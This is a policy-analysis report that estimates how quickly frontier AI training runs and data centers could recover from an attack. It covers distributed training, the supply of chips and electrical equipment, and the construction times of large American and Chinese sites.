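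In its largest reported test of DiLoCo, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Training ran more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods of synchronizing the sites. On benchmarks, models trained with DiLoCo averaged 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

Frontier models are much larger, and the loss of efficiency at that scale is uncertain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimated this loss with a simulator and found that splitting a run added much computation only when there were many sites with little memory and slow links. The clearest frontier example is Google's largest Gemini 2.5 run, which lost little time despite spanning several data centers. But Google kept the chips synchronized at every step, which requires much faster links than DiLoCo.

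A run that already spans several sites may not need to move. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that losing a data center under DiLoCo destroys only that site's work since the last exchange, which would be about eight minutes in the example above. The run then continues more slowly. Losing one of four equal sites would cut its speed to three-quarters, so the remaining work would take a third longer.

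Cutting the links between sites would do less damage than destroying a site, because each site can keep training alone for a while. In one short run of a 70-million-parameter model, Reddy found that missing a fifth of the exchanges raised the loss by about 2 percent. Long outages could be worse than short ones. In tests on a network with 22,000 parameters, missing more than a fifth of the exchanges raised the loss by about 7 percent with short outages and 16 percent with long ones.

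DiLoCo also lets a developer add accelerators as they become free. In Google's tests on a model with two billion parameters, doubling the capacity for half the computation cut the training time by 25 percent. The same additions saved no time in a conventional run, because copying the model to the new machines and synchronizing distant sites offset the gain. Google also mixed two generations of its own chips in one run without lowering the model's scores, but did not mix chips from different manufacturers.

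### Why reinforcement learning is easier to move

In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts need a fresh copy of the parameters from time to time and send back text, but they do not exchange gradients. A copy of the K2 Team's largest model would take about 20 minutes to send at 5 gigabits per second, and an attempt 100,000 tokens long is less than a megabyte. Only the group of machines that updates the parameters needs the fast internal links of a pretraining run.

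A developer could therefore rebuild the group of machines that updates the model's parameters at one site and spread the machines that generate attempts across many others. It could even use machines that normally serve customers, since generating an attempt takes much the same computation as answering a question. Distant machines would sometimes use slightly outdated parameters, which makes training less efficient if the lag is too long.

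### The delay from a move

Suppose a 90-day run loses its site after 30 days and a recent checkpoint survives. The developer needs 14 days to restart elsewhere, and 60 days of work remain at the original speed. If speed is proportional to the number of accelerators, the delay is

> days to move + days of work left × (old accelerators ÷ new accelerators − 1)

With half as many accelerators, the last 60 days of work take 120. The delay is 14 + 60 = 74 days.

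| Accelerators compared with the lost site | Days to finish after the move | Total delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 120 | 74 |
| Three-quarters as many | 80 | 34 |
| The same number | 60 | 14 |
| A quarter more | 48 | 2 |

If the attack came on day 80, only ten days of work would remain, so finishing on half the accelerators would delay the model by 24 days instead of 74. An attacker who waits until a run is nearly complete therefore gains little by destroying the site unless they also destroy the checkpoints.

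By the same arithmetic, switching to a different chip would finish the run sooner than continuing on half the accelerators if the switch restored full speed and the software work added less than 60 days. The developer could also keep training at half speed while its engineers prepared the new code.

### Taking capacity from customers

If the lost run used 250,000 H100 equivalents and the developer can free half that many by stopping experiments, taking the other 125,000 from customers would cut the delay from 74 days to 14. For a company of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, those 125,000 are about 14 percent of the capacity serving customers.

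*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, earns nearly $200 million a month. Such a site has roughly the 125,000 H100 equivalents in this example, so two months of its computing would be worth about $400 million. The developer would lose more than that in sales, because it charges customers more than the computing costs. Anthropic's sales in 2025 were $4.5 billion, and it spent $2.7 billion serving customers. At that ratio, the developer would lose about $670 million in sales, or $11 million for each day saved.

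A leading developer could afford this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The cost would be higher if customers switched permanently to a competitor, but a government that thought it was in a race for military dominance might still consider it worth paying.

Developers already shift capacity between customers and training. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. After an attack, a developer could likewise take accelerators from customers only when demand was low. If it then did half of the remaining work at full speed and the other half at half speed, finishing would take 90 days, a delay of 44 days.

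### When there is nowhere to go

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so moving a run may depend on a cloud company's consent. Some of the accelerators that serve their models are part of services run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the developers may be unable to reassign them. Epoch AI estimates that these services accounted for roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

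A developer could also rent computing capacity from another company. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But little of the rest is probably idle. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the supply is growing three- to fourfold. Unless a government intervened, the developer would have to outbid companies that were already using the machines.

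A company can rent an entire site from another, as Anthropic has done in a deal with SpaceX that costs $1.25 billion a month and also covers part of a second site. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If SpaceX lost the site it still relies on, it could try to take back the one it rents to Anthropic, which would then have to replace that capacity.

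Developers with only one suitable cluster would find it hardest to move a run. A secret military project might have only one even in a country with plenty of commercial data centers, because it could not trust their security. A very large run could also have only one suitable cluster. Epoch AI projects that if training runs keep growing at their recent pace, the largest will soon use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, more than any single site has today.

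Some supporters of MAIM would like states to remain this vulnerable. A reply under Wildeford's article suggests that rivals who valued the stability of mutual sabotage might agree to concentrate their computing, even after technology let them spread it out. Each government would then have to accept that losing one site could stop its project until it rebuilt.

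## Replacing destroyed accelerators

Rebuilding a site requires buying new accelerators, and in late 2026 chip makers cannot keep up with existing orders. The wait for chips matters most when the attack destroys the accelerators but leaves a usable building and power supply, or when the developer has another building ready for new ones.

### From wafer to working rack

An accelerator starts as a disc of silicon called a wafer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, prints circuits on the wafer and cuts it into logic dies, the parts that do the computing. Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and HBM on a base with thousands of fine connections. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator combines two logic dies and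 eight stacks of HBM. Finally, manufacturers build the accelerators into servers and racks, and the operator installs, connects and tests them.

| Step | Approximate timing |
|---|---|
| Making the logic dies | 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| Obtaining the HBM | At least 8 weeks before |
| Packaging | 8 weeks before |
| Server assembly, delivery, installation and testing | 4 months after the chip is sold |

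The first three figures come from Epoch AI, and they may leave out part of the time a wafer spends in the factory. Cottier and Bye (2026) assume the last figure for Huawei's chips in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Epoch AI also allows several months for Nvidia chips going to OpenAI. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of them by December, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

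By these figures, an accelerator takes almost eight months to get from logic die to working rack, about six from the start of packaging, and four once it is finished. An operator in a hurry might be faster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three months to fill a completed building with servers.

### What limits production

In 2025, AI chip production was limited by the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into phones and computers, so AI companies could get more by outbidding phone makers.

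That changed in 2026, when the main families of accelerators all moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Chiam, Xie and Wang estimated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that AI would take just under 60 percent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometer lines above planned capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC cannot add much more capacity without new factories, which take two to four years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

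Packaging has become easier to get. In June, TrendForce (2026) reported a forecast that the shortfall would shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent by the end of the year, and TSMC can send some of this work to other companies. Memory remains scarce, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. The tightest constraint in late 2026 is probably 3-nanometer logic, with high-bandwidth memory close behind. A buyer that secured extra logic dies would still need memory.

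Even so, chip output is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, with twice the computing capacity of the previous quarter's shipments.

Orders have grown even faster. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November, more than four times its revenue for the quarter. TSMC has sold its capacity for the next process, 2-nanometer, through 2028. It has also sold all the output of a planned Arizona factory that was not yet under construction in May.

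### The replacement formula

The time needed to replace lost accelerators is

> lead time + chips lost ÷ (annual output × share the buyer can claim)

Lead time is the wait between ordering new chips and having the first ones running. The second term is the time the production line takes to make enough chips.

Suppose an attack destroys 400,000 accelerators, manufacturers make 8 million a year, and the buyer can get 20 percent of them. The buyer then receives 1.6 million a year, so replacing the 400,000 takes three months plus the lead time.

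With Nvidia's actual output of 5.9 million, the same calculation gives about four months. This assumes that the developer replaces every lost chip, but it may need fewer because the new ones are faster. If the 400,000 lost chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the developer would have lost the equivalent of a million H100s, about as much as OpenAI's largest site holds. Nvidia's average chip in 2026 is worth 3.9 H100s, so about 256,000 new ones would restore the lost capacity. A buyer with a 20 percent share of Nvidia's output would receive that many in 2.6 months.

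Even this estimate may be too long, because it uses the average output for the whole year. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If Nvidia's output grows at that rate, its December output would be about 1.5 times the annual average, and the wait would fall to 1.7 months.

With the more cautious figure of 2.6 months, the total is 6.6 months if the developer can get finished chips from stock and 10.3 months if TSMC has to start with new logic dies. Training could resume on part of the cluster before the last chips arrived.

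Most of that time is lead time, which does not depend on how many chips the attack destroyed. Destroying twice as many would add only another 2.6 months. A buyer with no existing contract would have a longer lead time because it would also have to wait for a place in the queue. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive did not expect supply to meet demand before 2027.

### How much one buyer can claim

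A 20 percent share is realistic only for the largest buyers. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, much of it in its own TPUs. A buyer that could get only 5 percent of Nvidia's output would wait the lead time plus more than ten months for a million H100 equivalents.

Money is not the main obstacle. Epoch AI puts the price of one of Nvidia's recent chips at roughly $40,000, so 256,000 of them would cost about $10 billion. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together planned to spend almost $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. But to hold a 20 percent share of Nvidia's data center sales, a company has to keep buying at that rate all year. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October, so a 20 percent share would have cost about $21.5 billion that quarter.

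A large buyer also has plans for the chips it has already ordered. Suppose a developer was going to receive 20 percent of Nvidia's output to fill new sites, and uses the first 2.6 months of deliveries to replace the lost cluster. The interrupted run can resume, but the new sites fill up 2.6 months late. The developer has a million fewer H100 equivalents than planned until it gets chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

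### Jumping the queue

The quickest source of replacements is existing stock. Nvidia and AMD keep raw materials, half-finished chips and finished chips, and getting finished chips saves a buyer the 16 weeks of manufacturing. Google and Amazon may have less to spare. Epoch AI assumes they put the chips they design straight into use.

A developer could also redirect chips meant for another of its sites. Data centers usually receive their chips near the end of construction, so chips for a new building that is late or has no electricity may be in a warehouse. The developer could install them at the attacked site if its power and cooling still work. Otherwise, it can move the run to the new site when that site opens.

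A government could press a chip designer to serve one customer first. The United States has the most influence here, because Nvidia is an American company. Nvidia has shown it can switch production between products. In March 2026, when uncertainty about export rules held up sales of its older H200 chip to China, it moved capacity at TSMC to its newest generation, Vera Rubin.

Phone makers are another source of capacity. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving 5 percent of the 3-nanometer wafers planned for phones in 2026 to accelerators would yield about 100,000 more Rubin chips. Moving 25 percent would yield about 700,000, more than enough to replace the 400,000 in the example. These chips would still need memory and packaging, and would take about eight months to reach a working rack.

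Memory is harder to divert than logic. A one-quarter drop in sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of a year's HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the same wafers would meet only about 20 to 27 percent of that demand, even if manufacturers could convert their lines at once.

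Renting accelerators would avoid the wait for manufacturing, but few are available. Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had already taken everything. CNAS notes that renting an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

A developer could move a run to older chips that it had been using for lighter work, though it would need more of them and more electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Few older chips are likely to be idle. Meta, for example, is keeping some of its older data centers open longer than planned because it cannot get new servers fast enough.

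### Shortages that money cannot fix

Long-term contracts cover much of the world's production of logic and memory chips, and CNAS warns that extra capacity may be unavailable at any price. Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch to HBM, because ordinary memory has become so expensive that it earns about as much as HBM does at existing contract prices, or more. A buyer in an emergency would have to offer more than those prices and then wait for the manufacturer to make the HBM.

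The formula also assumes that the attack hit only one buyer. If three American developers each lost a million H100 equivalents, giving each of them 20 percent of Nvidia's output would leave 40 percent for all other customers. If the three got a combined 30 percent instead, replacing all their clusters would take 5.2 months rather than 2.6, plus the lead time. An attack on the chip factories would reduce the total output available.

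### American, Chinese and Russian buyers

American companies are first in line for new accelerators. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers have also arranged supplies years ahead. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms are to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

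Chinese developers have smaller sites than American developers, but also far fewer chips to replace any that are destroyed. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Using satellite images, Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Huawei's output in 2026 is about 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

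The table applies the second term of the formula to both countries.

| Capacity lost (H100 equivalents) | Supplier | Share claimed | Months, without lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Nvidia | 20% | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | Nvidia | 5% | 10.4 |
| 81,000 (Horinger) | Huawei | 20% | 5.5 |
| 81,000 (Horinger) | Huawei | 50% | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | Huawei | 20% | 68 |

With the same 20 percent share of chip output, China would take twice as long to replace Horinger's accelerators as the United States would take to replace those at a site 12 times its size. The Chinese government could shorten the wait by giving one project half of Huawei's output, but every other Chinese customer would then get fewer chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei already has too few chips for its Chinese customers and has put off selling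 them abroad.

The table probably overstates how quickly Huawei could replace training chips, because half of its 2026 chips are 950PRs. The 950PR uses slower memory than HBM, and Huawei designed it mainly for reading users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answers does. The other half are equivalent to roughly 490,000 H100s. If a training cluster needed chips with HBM, Huawei would take ten months to replace Horinger's chips using a fifth of that half.

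Huawei's supply could get worse. More than half of the chips with HBM that it makes in 2026 use memory that it stockpiled before American export controls cut off the supply or obtained through smuggling in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100 equivalents, and a buyer getting 20 percent of that each year would need 21 months to replace Horinger. Nvidia's output is rising, so 1 percent of it will be larger by 2028.

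Export controls lengthen the wait for replacements because limits on HBM and chipmaking machines hold down China's own production, and limits on finished chips restrict what it can import. The United States has controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year. In November 2026, Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) still listed new American export rules among the uncertainties facing Nvidia.

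A change in those rules could matter more than anything Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing capacity than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so replacing Horinger's capacity would take about 81,000 of them, less than 3 percent of such a sale. But if the United States had sabotaged the site, it would be very unlikely to license the replacements. China has no comparable control over what Nvidia sells to Americans.

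Chinese developers could also try to replace destroyed chips with smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about eight times Horinger's capacity and a third of all the AI computing power in the country. But those chips arrived over several years, and their owners are presumably using them. Developers who could not get more would have to train on domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes this as possible but more expensive, partly because the software for those chips is unstable and poorly documented.

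Russia is in a much weaker position to replace destroyed accelerators. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s. Nvidia released that chip in 2020, but Russia cannot easily replace it. The formula is not useful for a country with no reliable supplier, because the wait depends on what smugglers can find.

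### What can be salvaged

An attack can close a data center without destroying all its accelerators, because a strike may damage one building and leave the next intact. At Horinger, for example, the working AI servers are in three buildings, and the largest holds about half the site's capacity.

Fire and water can ruin machines that the strike missed. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, the damage set off fire-suppression systems, and the water did further harm. Amazon promised to replace the damaged equipment. There are few public figures on how many accelerators survive fire or water damage, so any salvage rate is a guess.

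If half of the 400,000 accelerators in the earlier example survived, the developer would need half as many replacements, and the 2.6 months would fall to 1.3. The lead time would stay the same, so the total would fall only from 6.6 months to 5.3. For a developer with a 20 percent share of Huawei's HBM chips, saving half of the accelerators at Horinger would cut the wait by five months. In Russia, salvaged chips might be the only ones available.

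A chip that switches on after a fire may still be unfit for training, because heat or moisture could have left faults that cause silent data corruption, like those in the servers Ma and colleagues studied. The operator would have to test every salvaged machine before using it in a large run, and could assign doubtful ones to tasks where wrong answers are easy to catch.

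## Replacing transformers, switchgear and generators

A developer that has saved or replaced its accelerators still needs electricity to run them. American buyers wait an average of almost two and a half years for a large transformer, several times as long as a big customer would wait for new chips. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) argues that this wait determines how fast the AI buildout can proceed. It would also determine how fast a site could be rebuilt after an attack if the owner had to order a new transformer and could not run the site without it.

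### From the grid to the rack

Electricity reaches a large data center over high-voltage lines, which lose less power than low-voltage ones. The lines end at a substation, where large power transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers cut the current if there is a fault. Switchgear divides the supply among the buildings, and smaller transformers at each building lower the voltage again. Cables and metal bars carry the power to the racks. Some sites generate their own power with gas turbines or engines, which may feed the switchgear directly.

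The effect of a failure depends on how much of the site the failed part serves. A broken busbar (a metal bar that carries power) stops a few rows of racks, and a failed small transformer stops a hall or a building. Losing the whole substation cuts off everything that relies on the grid. Losing one of several turbines reduces the available power, while losing a backup generator has no effect unless the main supply also fails. If the cooling plant stops, the accelerators have to slow down or shut off within minutes, even with full power.

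Most data centers can keep running through a short grid failure. Batteries supply power for a few seconds while diesel generators start. CCTV Finance, a Chinese state television channel, reports that these generators must start within 10 to 15 seconds, and that a building with 50,000 square meters of floor space now needs 50 to 60 of them. At two megawatts each, they could supply 100 to 120 megawatts.

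### Quoted lead times

The most widely used American averages for lead times come from the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* gives the firm's survey results for the second quarter of 2025. Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times* has rougher ranges for other equipment in 2024 and 2025. Giga Energy, a supplier to data centers, cites a Wood Mackenzie average for distribution transformers, the small ones nearest the user.

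Manufacturers' order books show how long a new customer would wait for a generator. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that GE Vernova was taking reservations in July for turbines to be delivered in 2031. According to 凤凰网's *AI算力引爆柴油发电机需求 海内外厂商订单排至2028年* (2026), Cummins, Caterpillar and Rolls-Royce had filled their production schedules for large diesel generators into 2027 or 2028.

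| Equipment | Quoted wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 29 months on average | POWER Magazine |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | 33 months on average | POWER Magazine |
| Medium transformers (about 10 to 100 megawatts) | 18 to 30 months | Virtue Market Research |
| Distribution transformers | 7 months on average | Giga Energy |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 12 to 18 months | Virtue Market Research |
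| High-voltage switchgear insulated with gas | 18 to 24 months | Virtue Market Research |
| Switchgear, all types | 10 months on average | POWER Magazine |
| Large gas turbines | More than 4 years | Martucci |
| Backup generators | Up to about 2 years | 凤凰网 |

Public figures for large cooling units are scarce.

Estimates of the wait for large transformers range from one year to five, partly because "large" covers many sizes. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) puts the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for the biggest units. Other figures describe the worst case, such as the waits of "up to four years" in *Solving the Gridlock*, from the American energy research group RMI. The average could still be two and a half years.

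Averages can also understate the wait. Giga Energy points out that the seven-month average for distribution transformers includes the small units on residential utility poles, so a data center ordering much bigger ones should expect to wait longer.

Sellers also count lead times from different starting points. Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed by POWER Magazine, offers a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the engineering drawings. He says there is no shortage and blames utilities for buying only from familiar suppliers. Tarver adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory price, so he has an interest in saying this. But RMI also notes that some countries have spare production capacity, so a buyer in a hurry could probably get a transformer sooner than average by considering unfamiliar factories.

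### Why large transformers take so long

Most of the wait for a new transformer is time in a queue. An earlier POWER Magazine article put lead times at 30 to 60 weeks before the pandemic and 120 to 130 weeks by the end of 2023. They rose mainly because demand outgrew factory capacity, and demand is still growing. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) cites a Johns Hopkins University study in which data centers account for up to two-thirds of the equipment shortfall expected in the United States by 2030.

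Manufacturers cannot easily build standard units in advance, because utilities order equipment to suit their own voltages and substations. The factory has to start each order with new drawings, and a finished unit may not fit anywhere else. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026), estimates that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers to each design.

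A transformer's core is made of thin sheets of a special steel whose crystals line up to reduce energy losses. Only one American mill makes this steel. Skilled workers do much of the assembly by hand, and each finished unit has to pass high-voltage tests. Virtue Market Research lists the shortage of test bays among the main constraints. Even a small part can delay delivery. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current through the transformer's casing.

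American factories met only 20 percent of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025, according to RMI. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, explains that past booms and busts made manufacturers wary of expanding. They are now adding capacity. Siemens Energy expects to start production at a new plant in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to open a larger one in Virginia by 2028. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, still expects the shortage to last through 2030.

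Delivery is slow too. The largest transformers weigh about 400 tons, and the United States imports most of those it buys. Once a transformer arrives by sea, the owner needs a special rail car or truck to move it and a route whose bridges can bear the load.

### Repairs, spares and borrowed equipment

Damaged transformers can sometimes be repaired instead of replaced. In April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility, PG&E, rerouted power around the substation and had it working again in 27 days. If a fire had burned out the cores and windings, much less of the equipment would have been repairable.

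Some utilities keep spares or share them with others. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2023 that the cost of buying and moving large transformers kept some utilities from holding any in reserve. Gordon thinks a useful government stockpile would be very difficult to create because designs vary so much, and favors helping small utilities join industry sharing programs.

An AI developer is better placed to keep spares than most utilities. If it builds several sites to one design, one spare can protect all of them. It also has more to lose from waiting for a replacement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that opening a 100-megawatt data center a year late reduces its lifetime value by about $550 million. A spare transformer costs a small fraction of that. The loss would probably be greater at a site already in use, where a full set of chips would stand idle.

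Mobile transformers are spares designed to be easy to transport. In a 2012 exercise, engineers trucked three of them from St. Louis to a substation near Houston and had them carrying power in less than a week. Together the three did the job of one very large transformer, but each was light enough to move by road. The exercise shows how quickly a crew can install replacements when the equipment already exists and the site is ready.

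A developer can also take equipment meant for its own unfinished sites. Companies now order years ahead, sometimes before they have a customer. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to supply Microsoft with electricity from them, according to Global Data Center Hub. A company that opens 1,000 megawatts of new sites a year and orders transformers 128 weeks ahead has enough on order for about 2,500 megawatts. If deliveries are evenly spaced, it receives enough for a 200-megawatt site every 2.4 months. Diverting that many transformers to a damaged site would delay the new sites by about 2.4 months, if the transformers suit the damaged site.

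Buyers can also shorten their wait by paying more. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, expects manufacturers to serve "whoever can pay the highest premium" first, and data center companies can usually outbid a small utility.

A government might intervene to help a project it considered vital. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (April 2026) authorized support for American production of grid equipment. Section 303 funds purchases and new capacity, which take time to have an effect. Another part of the law lets the government require American companies to fill defense orders first, but that power would not bind the foreign factories that make most of the country's large transformers.

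### Running without the substation

Backup generators could keep part or all of a site running while the owner waited for replacements. Generators supplying a 200-megawatt site would burn about 1.2 million liters of diesel a day, or about 40 tanker loads, at a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. Even at $2 a liter, the fuel would cost $72 million a month, less than a fifth of the roughly $400 million a month the site could earn, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate. But air-quality permits normally limit how long emergency generators can run, and many generators are not built to run continuously for months. A developer that relied on checkpoints to survive power cuts might also have bought too few generators to run the whole cluster.

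Small gas turbines and engines are better suited to long use if the site has enough gas. SpaceXAI used mobile turbines to start its first Memphis cluster in 2024 before the grid could supply enough power. Caterpillar is resuming production of a ten-megawatt gas engine it stopped making in 2022 (Owens, 2026, *Caterpillar sales surpass $20B as generators for data centers take off*). Twenty of these would supply 200 megawatts, but a new buyer would have to wait for them too. Caterpillar's total order backlog reached $78 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost double the year before (Owens, 2026, *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*). On-site power avoids the queue for a grid connection but draws on a limited supply of turbines (Brookings, 2026, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*).

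Batteries can cover only short gaps in power. Running a 200-megawatt site for one day takes 4,800 megawatt-hours, and the owner would then need another source of power to recharge the batteries. They are more useful alongside a limited temporary supply, because they can meet brief peaks in demand that would otherwise overload it.

A site that has lost only some of its transformers can run at part load. Suppose a 200-megawatt site has four transformers, any three of which can carry the full load. Losing one would not slow the run. Losing two would leave two-thirds of the power, so a run with 60 days of work left would finish about 30 days late even if no replacements arrived. Limiting the power of every accelerator might slow the run slightly less than switching a third of them off, because chips usually do more work per unit of electricity when they run below full power.

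### A site that loses its substation and keeps its chips

Consider a site with 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which draws roughly 200 megawatts. An attack destroys the substation but leaves the chips, the buildings, the cooling and the incoming power line intact. Assume that the owner needs one month to assess and clear the damage and two to install and test new equipment. The time to restore grid power is then

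> 1 month + the longer of (transformers, breakers) + 2 months

The table uses the upper end of each range. For the broker's offer, it allows two months to agree on the drawings. A buyer at the front of the queue waits as long as buyers did before the shortage, when breakers took up to nine months.

| How the owner gets the equipment | Transformers (months) | Breakers (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
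| New order at the average wait | 29 | 18 | 32 |
| Broker's offer | 16 | 18 | 21 |
| Front of the queue | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| Diverted from the owner's new sites | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

With the broker's faster transformers, the breakers become the slowest item.

If the attack had also destroyed the chips, a buyer with a fifth of Nvidia's output could have replaced them in about five to eight months. The electrical equipment therefore determines how long rebuilding takes if the owner has to order it new, even from the front of the queue. If the owner can divert equipment already on its way, the two waits are about equal, and the chips could well take longer.

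However, the owner could avoid waiting for the substation by moving the surviving chips to a new building that has power but no chips yet. Accelerators are much easier to move than transformers, and Epoch AI allows three months to fill a completed building with servers. Empty buildings with power are easier to find when chips are scarcer than electricity, and will be rare when electricity is scarcer.

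The training run could resume even sooner. If the backup generators supplied 120 megawatts, they could power about three-fifths of the cluster. If restarting took a week and 60 days of work remained at the original speed, the run would finish 47 days late. Moving it to an equally large cluster would take 14 days under the earlier assumptions. Losing a substation that takes 32 months to replace might therefore delay the current model by two to seven weeks, although the developer would be short of computing capacity for much longer.

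In China, by contrast, a developer that lost both its chips and its power equipment would probably wait longer to replace the chips. China makes more transformers than any other country. It also exported 4,547 large diesel generators in the first nine months of 2026, well over a hundred a week, and about a week's exports could power a 200-megawatt site. Replacing the chips at Huawei's Horinger site could take ten months even after deliveries began.

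## How fast gigawatt data centers are built

If an attack destroys buildings as well as equipment, the owner also has to rebuild. The best evidence of how long this takes comes from the current construction boom, in which several American sites have reached or approached a gigawatt, enough to power about a million homes.

### Seven large sites

Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images, permits and company statements. It treats construction as starting when crews visibly begin work on the land. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after the roof goes on, or later if power or cooling is still missing. Many dates in the table are therefore estimates, and the later ones are forecasts. The capacities include electricity for computing equipment but not for cooling.

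| Site and owner or main user | Work began | First computers running | Running in late 2026 | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis (xAI) | April 2024 | August 2024 | 340 MW | 340 MW, July 2025 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW, early 2027 |
| Stargate, Abilene (OpenAI) | May 2024 | September 2025 | 824 MW | 824 MW, November 2026 |
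| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | June 2025 | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, early 2028 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | April 2022 | September 2025 | 676 MW | 1,022 MW, mid-2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | December 2024 | End of 2028 | 0 | 2,064 MW, end of 2029 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | October 2023 | June 2025 | 170 MW | 351 MW, early 2028 |

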